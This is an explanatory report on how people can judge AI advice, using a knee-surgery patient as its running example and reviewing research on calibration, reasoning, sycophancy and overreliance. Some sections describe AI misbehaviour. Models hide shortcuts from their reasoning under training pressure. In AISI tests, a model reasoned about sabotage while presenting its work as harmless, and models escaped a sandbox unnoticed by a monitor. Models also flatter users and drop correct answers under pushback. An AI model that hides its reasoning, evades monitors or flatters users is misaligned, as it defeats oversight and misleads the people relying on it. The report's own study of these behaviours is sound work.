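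They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands, measured the gap in each band between the stated probability and how often the option was right, and took a weighted average of the gaps. Post-training, which produces the version the public uses, made the models more accurate but less well calibrated, so their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. After post-training, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, answered 69% of questions correctly, up from 63%, but its average gap grew from 7 to 17 percentage points.

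Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. They showed each model the same question and answer, with the answer placed in either the model's side of the conversation or the user's. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models gave figures that were on average 18 points higher when the answer was on their side.

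This suggests an easy precaution for users, which is to copy a model's answer into a new conversation, present it as their own, and ask how likely it is to be right. But the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. Models had to rate all four options for every question, and three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their calibration. The leading models of late 2026 are also much stronger than the six in the experiment and may behave differently.

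Models also differ in whether they answer when they are likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found large differences between leading models in autumn 2026. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the firm measured the share that the model answered wrongly when it could have declined. The table shows what this means for a user, using three invented models and 100 questions.

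| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 3 | 27 | 10% | 96% |
| B | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| C | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 94% |

A benchmark that counts only right answers gives A and B the same score, although a novice should trust an answer from A far more. The guessing rate is also not enough by itself. B and C are equally likely to guess when they don't know the answer, but C is wrong much less often because it knows more of the answers. A novice therefore needs both the score and the guessing rate, preferably for questions like their own.

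### Whether displayed reasoning explains the answer

Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, such as looking up an answer it should work out, and penalises it whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the developer can't tell from the reasoning alone which has happened.

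Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes a shortcut on 10% of tasks, admits it in 80% of those cases, and wrongly reports one in 1% of the others. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one falls from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose the penalty has cut the admission rate to 20% without changing how often the model takes shortcuts. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut then lowers the chance only to about 8%, so the reader learns very little from it. An admission is still strong evidence of a shortcut in both cases.

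A model's reasoning can also differ from the explanation it gives the user. AISI looked at cases in which Claude Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage that it had reasoned about earlier in the task. In 65% of them, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. For two older Claude models, the figure was between 5% and 8%. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. The tests were designed to provoke sabotage, so a patient can't use these figures to estimate how often a model's medical explanations mislead.

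Stronger models also need to write out less of their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's recent tests. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a good competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a named topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often they do this unprompted. But a model that can solve a problem with no visible working could, in principle, show working that differs from how it reached its answer.

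### Should users see a model's reasons at all?

Lack and colleagues think asking models for reasons should be "actively discouraged". Displayed reasoning uses phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which make a system sound like a person thinking carefully. In their view, this makes the system look like something that could have judgement, and people then defer to it because they believe AI is cleverer than people. They don't claim that sounding human is enough on its own, since everyone knows people they wouldn't ask to calculate a dose.

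Lack and colleagues say that people should base their trust in an AI system on its results in trials, and that an explanation is no substitute. Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help a given group of patients. People likewise judge a washing machine by whether the cycle ends at the time shown on the display.

The opposing case comes from people who oversee AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a weak monitor catches more when it can read a stronger model's reasoning. It also found that asking the model follow-up questions, and giving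 the monitor the model's reasoning about them, helped further. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different readers in mind. A monitor searching the reasoning for signs of trouble can compare it with what the system did, but a patient deciding whether to believe a medical conclusion has very little to compare the reasoning with. Lack and colleagues accept that written reasoning may be useful for moderating a system's output, so a developer could keep it readable for monitors without offering it to patients as grounds for trust.

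But their advice to stop asking for reasons goes too far. They are right that a fluent explanation is weak evidence for a conclusion, but an explanation can also contain exoteric statements, which a layperson can check. If the model says that a national guideline recommends exercises first, the patient can look up the guideline. If it says that a 60-year-old patient is under 40, the patient can correct it. Someone who sees only "have the operation" can do neither. The patient should treat the reasons as a list of things to check, and give little weight to those that can't be checked.

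### Agreeable answers

Training can give a language model something like a bias, even though the model has no financial stake in its advice. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a second program to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second program scores highly.

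Novices can't judge accuracy in fields they don't know, and people like to hear that they are right, so training a language model on people's ratings can reward agreement as well as accuracy. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The program that scores the model's answers during training learns to score agreement slightly higher, and the model can raise its score by agreeing in every conversation. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

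*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that found this tendency across models trained on human preferences and traced it partly to those preferences. It also cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a user merely asked whether they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

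A model's agreement is therefore weak evidence for the knee patient. A patient who writes "I think I need surgery, don't I?" may get a yes that a neutral question wouldn't have produced. If the model would agree whether or not surgery was needed, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that surgery is needed. The patient would do better to describe the knee without saying which answer they hope for.

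### What it means when a model gives way

Many users test an answer by objecting to it. Alnasser and colleagues put 2,310 scripted objections to 14 models to see how they would respond. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and some questioned the model's competence or its right to give advice. The script did not depend on whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

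The models' replies expressed agreement or sympathy with the user 85% of the time and kept the original claim 65% of the time. About a third of replies contained an apology, and 59% of those still kept the original claim, so a user who takes an apology as a correction will often be mistaken.

Models dropped the claim in 15% of replies and replaced it with another in 1.5%. About 96% of their first answers to factual questions had been right. If models gave way on those questions as often as they did overall, at least three quarters of the answers they gave up were right, even if they gave up every wrong one. The rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

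So a model may give way only because the user objected, or stand firm only because it rarely gives way. Its reaction can still be evidence if it depends on whether the answer was right. Suppose that, when challenged, a model stands by 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A user who was 80% sure of an answer should then be about 84% sure if the model stands by it and 67% sure if it doesn't. The user would learn more by giving a reason for the objection, such as a sentence from a guideline that seems to contradict the answer, and checking whether the reply deals with it.

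In 57% of their replies to objections about health advice, models deferred to an outside authority, typically a doctor. This is sensible in general, but it is less useful to the knee patient, who has already seen two doctors who disagree.

### Outside assessors

Users who can't test a model themselves can look for someone who has, such as AISI, a meta-expert in Goldman's sense that tests new models before their release. 凤凰网科技 describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

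This figure leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs in this one. AISI was also testing a version with its safeguards switched off. The grounds for a verdict matter too. Suppose an assessor agrees with a company that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but only because they can't yet do much harm. That verdict could be wrong for the next model, whereas one based on good safeguards might still hold.

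Outside assessors can sometimes test what the public can't. The newest model in AISI's test escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but AISI identified it only by a code name, Derwent, without naming its developer, so readers have to trust AISI about the result. An assessor that needs a company's cooperation for access has some reason to be lenient, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, just as a manufacturer's unfavourable study of its own drug deserves more weight than a favourable one.

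A test of whether a model can escape from a sandbox doesn't show whether it gives good advice about knees. To judge that, the patient would need something closer to the clinical trials that Lack and colleagues have in mind. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes more broadly that trust in AI advisers should rest on demonstrated competence, on whether people can show the adviser's claims to be false, and on intellectually virtuous behaviour. The paper doesn't test any system against these requirements. Most of its authors work for Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, but the requirements would also apply to the company's own products. Intellectually virtuous behaviour is the easiest of the three to imitate, since training on human approval can reward a humble tone as readily as a confident one.

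### Asking a model which expert to trust

The patient could also give a model both doctors' opinions and ask which to believe. This brings back the regress, because the patient now has to know whether the model is a good judge of doctors. Researchers have begun to study how models respond to other people's authority.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 openly available models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying that a certain kind of person thought the answer was, for example, B. The medical endorsers ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician, and none of them gave a reason. In general, the models followed the endorsement more when the endorser's rank was higher.

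A small version of DeepSeek-R1 shows the effect most clearly. It got 54% of one set of medical questions right when no answer was endorsed. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. When a physician did, it fell by 36 points, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers.

Following a physician, which Mammen and colleagues call authority bias, isn't obviously a mistake. An adviser who is right 54% of the time should usually defer to one who is right 90% of the time. The same models also gained accuracy when the physician endorsed the right answer. The physicians in the experiment were wrong only because the researchers made them wrong. The researchers also read each model's choice from its probabilities for the options, without letting it write out its reasoning, so the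 models may do better in normal use.

The finding is also worrying because the models' only evidence of anyone's rank was the label, and anyone can type "a board-certified physician thinks". If a patient describes one doctor as "a leading surgeon" and the other as "someone at my local clinic", those descriptions may determine the model's answer regardless of what is wrong with the knee. A website's owners could describe its authors in the same way to influence models.

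*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models make good use of evidence about a partner's reliability. In each of 324 scenarios, a model had to decide three times whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. Each scenario stated how the partner's performance varied and what every action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

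Most models responded to the evidence but tended to buy too much protection. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was to skip an available test of the partner's work. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Across all models, more than half of the unnecessary tests would have had no value even if they were free, because no result could have improved the later decisions.

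GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a model can weigh evidence about reliability almost perfectly when someone supplies all the numbers. The knee patient can't tell the model how often the surgeon is right, or how much more likely she is to recommend an operation she would be paid for. Chu and Huang cite work by Wu and colleagues in which models took a speaker's motives into account in controlled tasks, but did so less consistently with realistic advertising, which is much closer to a clinic's website.

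The patient can at least test how much the doctors' titles affect a model's preference. They can give the model both recommendations and the reasons for them without saying who made which, then ask again in new conversations with the titles attached, first correctly and then swapped. If the model's preference changes with the titles, it is judging mostly by credentials, which the patient already knew both doctors had. If it prefers the same recommendation each time, its preference probably rests on the medical reasons, and the patient can ask which published trial would settle the matter.

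## How people rely on AI advice, and what improves it

A patient who asks a language model about a knee could run all of these tests, but one in a hurry may just believe the answer. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow an adviser more often than its accuracy warrants. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Experimenters can measure both mistakes by choosing advice they know to be right or wrong and seeing whether people follow it.

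### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if both were the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

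Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. During the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

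| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they were confidently right about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

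With feedback, people followed the adviser with the better record more often. Without it, they were no less likely to follow an adviser who had just given four wrong answers in a row. In the third experiment, people even followed the consistently wrong adviser slightly more often than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The 67% was a bad outcome for the participants, because the adviser's answer to the fifth question in the third experiment was always wrong, and everyone who followed it gave up a correct belief. Their choice was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so an adviser who had just been right four times out of four seemed more reliable than their own judgment. Using track records this way is sensible, but an adviser can exploit it by being honest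 until it matters.

Another 217 students in the third experiment got a one-line message naming an answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the message if the earlier ones had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. So students also learned from the accuracy of one-line messages, but conversation made the adviser much more persuasive whether its earlier advice had been right or wrong.

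Some participants noticed signs that the adviser was unreliable but didn't fully act on them. In the first experiment, people rated the consistently wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% adopted its last answer. In the third experiment, people without feedback resisted false claims better than true ones during the first four conversations, but this didn't make them warier of the adviser in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

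### AI advisers against human ones

The fourth experiment used 386 American adults recruited online. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, who had to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and the human adviser 65%.

This doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI system. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that their adviser was an AI system, but so did about half of those who talked to a person. GPT-5 also made a better case. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for human advisers. Even when defending the right answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations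 (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high). GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

This may also explain why a good record helped only the AI adviser. On the fifth question, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had been right on all the earlier questions and 55% of the time if it had been right on half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. If someone gets four answers right but explains them badly, people may think they were lucky.

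### Prior confidence and flattery

Being persuaded was evidence that the adviser was right, but only for people who had started out confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that, among people who were 90% sure of their first answer, AI advisers persuaded 77% of those who were wrong and 60% of those who were right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Among people who were 50% sure, the figures were 83% and 82%, a ratio of almost exactly 1. These people were in the same position as Scott Alexander with his books on ancient history. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure.

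The researchers also used a language model to label the techniques in 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the most consistent link with persuasion. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the link. Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not.

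The experiments have several limits. The first three used students at one American university, nobody earned money for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The researchers told the models to defend their assigned answers and let them invent facts. The results therefore apply most directly to an adviser that is trying to mislead, and a model that makes honest mistakes may be easier to catch.

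### When advice replaces "I don't know"

A person who can't answer a question can also decline to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model they used nearly always got these wrong.

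In one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically (35% without advice and 1% with it). In another experiment, access to an AI model cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them ask the model slightly less often. It also raised correct answers among those with access to the model from 10% to 17%, but they were still less accurate than people without AI advice.

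Participants had little reason to expect a model to be very bad at film costumes, so deferring to it wasn't obviously irrational. But it is worrying that they didn't notice how bad it was. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can at least treat that ignorance as a warning, and a fluent answer seems to remove the warning.

The overall effect of asking a model depends on how often it is right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people an AI assistant they could consult on reasoning problems that tempt them towards a wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects held at any level of reliability, access to the assistant would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Using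 the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning

Designers often hope that showing reasons beside an answer will help users catch mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI system's answer, and half of the answers were right. The groups differed in what they saw with each answer.

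| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones grew in every group that saw some kind of reasoning, and it grew as much with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against. The group that saw arguments for and against did accept wrong answers least often, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements,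 so its seven-point difference from the group that saw no reasoning could easily be chance.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, though people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants also had evidence to consult, and they often used it to recognize that a persuasive explanation was misleading.

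The type of problem seems to matter a great deal. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first tested 27 people on visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI system's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

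The same researchers then gave 80 people verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI system was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%, higher than the system's own score. The group that saw explanations accepted more of the system's right answers (89%, against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, against 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

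A likely reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument using only what is on the page, by comparing each step of the explanation with the question and seeing whether it follows. In Goldman's terms, the explanation consisted largely of exoteric statements. An explanation of why a knee needs surgery usually relies on statements the patient can't check, so the patient shouldn't expect the same benefit.

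Seeing an AI system's reasoning can also make people neglect information that only they have. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether an employer would hire each of 40 candidates. For the last 20, the researchers also gave participants each candidate's personality score and told them the AI system didn't have it. The score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the system's recommendation, but by 15.0 to 16.2 points among those who also saw its reasoning. Brief and long reasoning had similar effects.

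The loss is small, but it affects the part of the decision where the user has the most to contribute. A patient with an allergy that the model wasn't given information about is in the same position. Displaying faithful reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because even an accurate account of how the model reached its answer leaves out facts the model never had.

### Sources and confidence scores

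Sources have a better record than explanations at helping people judge AI advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, clickable links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's correct claims about data as more accurate, and its incorrect claims as less accurate, when the claims came with links to the analysis behind them.

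Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, directly compared sources with explanations. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, and 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation. People who read the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those who read the whole article, and faster. Those who read the explanation were also fast but missed more errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, as many users do.

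References help users judge an AI's answer only if they open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which references raised trust even when they were irrelevant or invented, and trust usually fell once people looked them up.

How much confidence scores help people depends on how well they match the accuracy of the advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles before and after seeing advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when right advice was labelled high and wrong advice low, but by 2 points when the labels were reversed. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled with high confidence and reject right advice labelled with low confidence.

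The 20 points are a best case because the researchers knew the answers and could attach "high" only to correct ones, whereas even a perfectly calibrated system is sometimes confident and wrong. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, showing the system's probabilities produced no clear improvement over showing its answer alone on either kind of problem.

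Warnings can reduce trust without making it more accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced overreliance but did not reliably help people use the advice appropriately. Of the three readers described at the beginning, such warnings may turn reader A into reader B rather than reader C.

### What users do outside the laboratory

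Anthropic teaches discernment as one of four skills in a course framework developed with two professors. *The 4Ds* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) defines it as being able to "thoughtfully and critically evaluate" an AI system's product (is the output accurate and relevant?), process (are there errors in the reasoning?) and performance (does the system communicate in a way that suits the user?). This definition is broader than the sense used so far, because it includes answers the user can check directly and matters of style.

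For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of these skills in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. About 12% of the conversations produced a document, a program or some other finished piece of work. In those, users gave more instructions at the start but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

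Polished work may look finished, which would be another case of clarity stopping people from looking further. Anthropic also offers less worrying explanations. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and users may test a program after the conversation ends, when Anthropic can't see them do so.

The index records whether users question Claude's reasoning, but not which of Claude's answers were wrong. It therefore can't measure discernment, because a user who challenges the bad answers looks the same as one who challenges everything. In the index, users who kept refining their request were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation for this reason, but longer conversations may just give users more opportunities to ask.

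In September 2026 Anthropic published interviews about how people check Claude's work. An AI interviewer spoke to 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses, of whom 94 finished. About 51% described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, another person or another AI system. Sixty-two people named an obstacle to judging the output. The most common was not knowing enough about the subject, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time.

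The company is studying its own product and has an interest in showing that customers can use it safely. The interviewees were volunteers already trying to get better at using AI, most of them used it daily, and nobody verified what they said. So the 51% is probably too high for users in general. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The findings that users question polished work less and often can't judge it are a little more credible, because they are less flattering to the company.

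Noticing a mistake doesn't always change how much people trust a model. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by language models. Of those who used the models, 49% said such mistakes had not changed their trust, 20% had lost a little and 31% had lost a lot. About 11% adjusted their trust to the stakes. One respondent would believe an answer completely when it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when it had to be right.

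### Habits with evidence behind them

Learning the right answer soon after taking advice is the best-supported way to improve how people rely on it. This feedback separated the groups in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and it made people less swayed by confident human advisers when Sah and colleagues provided it free. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a 20-cent bonus for right answers, combined with immediate feedback, raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because the experiment combined the two, we can't tell how much the feedback contributed on its own.

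Experimenters supplied the right answers in all of these studies, but a user has to find them. The user can start by asking the model questions they can already answer in the same field. They can also record the model's checkable claims and test them later, as the knee patient could in March.

Several experiments using different tasks also provide good support for opening the source and reading the relevant passage. The support for asking for the case against an answer is weaker. Palod and colleagues' result is uncertain, and the more successful debates described earlier used two opposed advisers and, in the best cases, verified quotations. A single model that writes both sides may not argue both equally thoroughly.

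People often recommend forming an opinion before looking at an AI system's answer. All the participants in Chen and colleagues' study did this, but seeing the AI's reasoning still made them neglect information that only they had. Forming an opinion first therefore doesn't solve the problem. It may still help, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

Anthropic and its interviewees recommend other habits that these studies did not test:

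- Write a short checklist of what usually goes wrong in a particular kind of work, and apply it to every draft.
- Approve each step of a long task instead of looking only at the result.
- Have a fresh copy of the model review the work. It hasn't seen the earlier conversation, but it is likely to share some of the first copy's errors.
- Let the model suggest when to stop and check. Anthropic has released a tool for this and says that early trials at a few companies were encouraging.
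- Ask someone who knows the subject. This addresses the obstacle that the interviewees named most often, although the user first has to find the right person.

Anthropic also suggests asking the model to quote the exact passage that supports each claim, and to label a claim "unsourced" if it has no such passage. If the user then finds the passage in the original, this is close to what the experiments on sources tested.

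### Rejecting good advice

Many participants in these experiments would have scored higher if they had trusted the AI system more. In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues told participants that the system had been right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for these puzzles, copying every answer would have given a score of about 76%, but participants averaged 50%. On the verbal logic questions, people who saw only the system's answer scored 48.5%, but would have scored 60% by copying it every time. They rejected more than a third of its correct answers.

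The right amount of suspicion depends on the adviser. Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with a model's advice, and suspicion leads them to reject half of the model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones.

| Model's right answers (of 100) | Errors the user corrects | Right answers the user spoils | User's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |

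The same habit produces 14 more correct answers with the weaker model and 4 fewer with the stronger one. It has no net effect when the model is right about 83% of the time.

Most of the experiments used advisers far below that level. The advice was right half the time in Palod's and Fregosi's experiments, 60% of the time in Cohen's main comparisons and almost never in Marcoccia's. Researchers need plenty of errors to see whether people catch them, but so many errors make suspicion look more useful than it would be with a model that is right 95% of the time on the user's kind of question. A user who doesn't know how often the model is right can't tell how useful suspicion would be.

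Checking a source avoids this trade-off better than general suspicion does, because it can also give people a reason to accept a right answer. Suppose the knee patient is inclined to dismiss a model's advice to mention their blood thinner to the surgeon as the usual caution. Reading the hospital's instructions for surgery would take a few minutes and could show that the advice was right.
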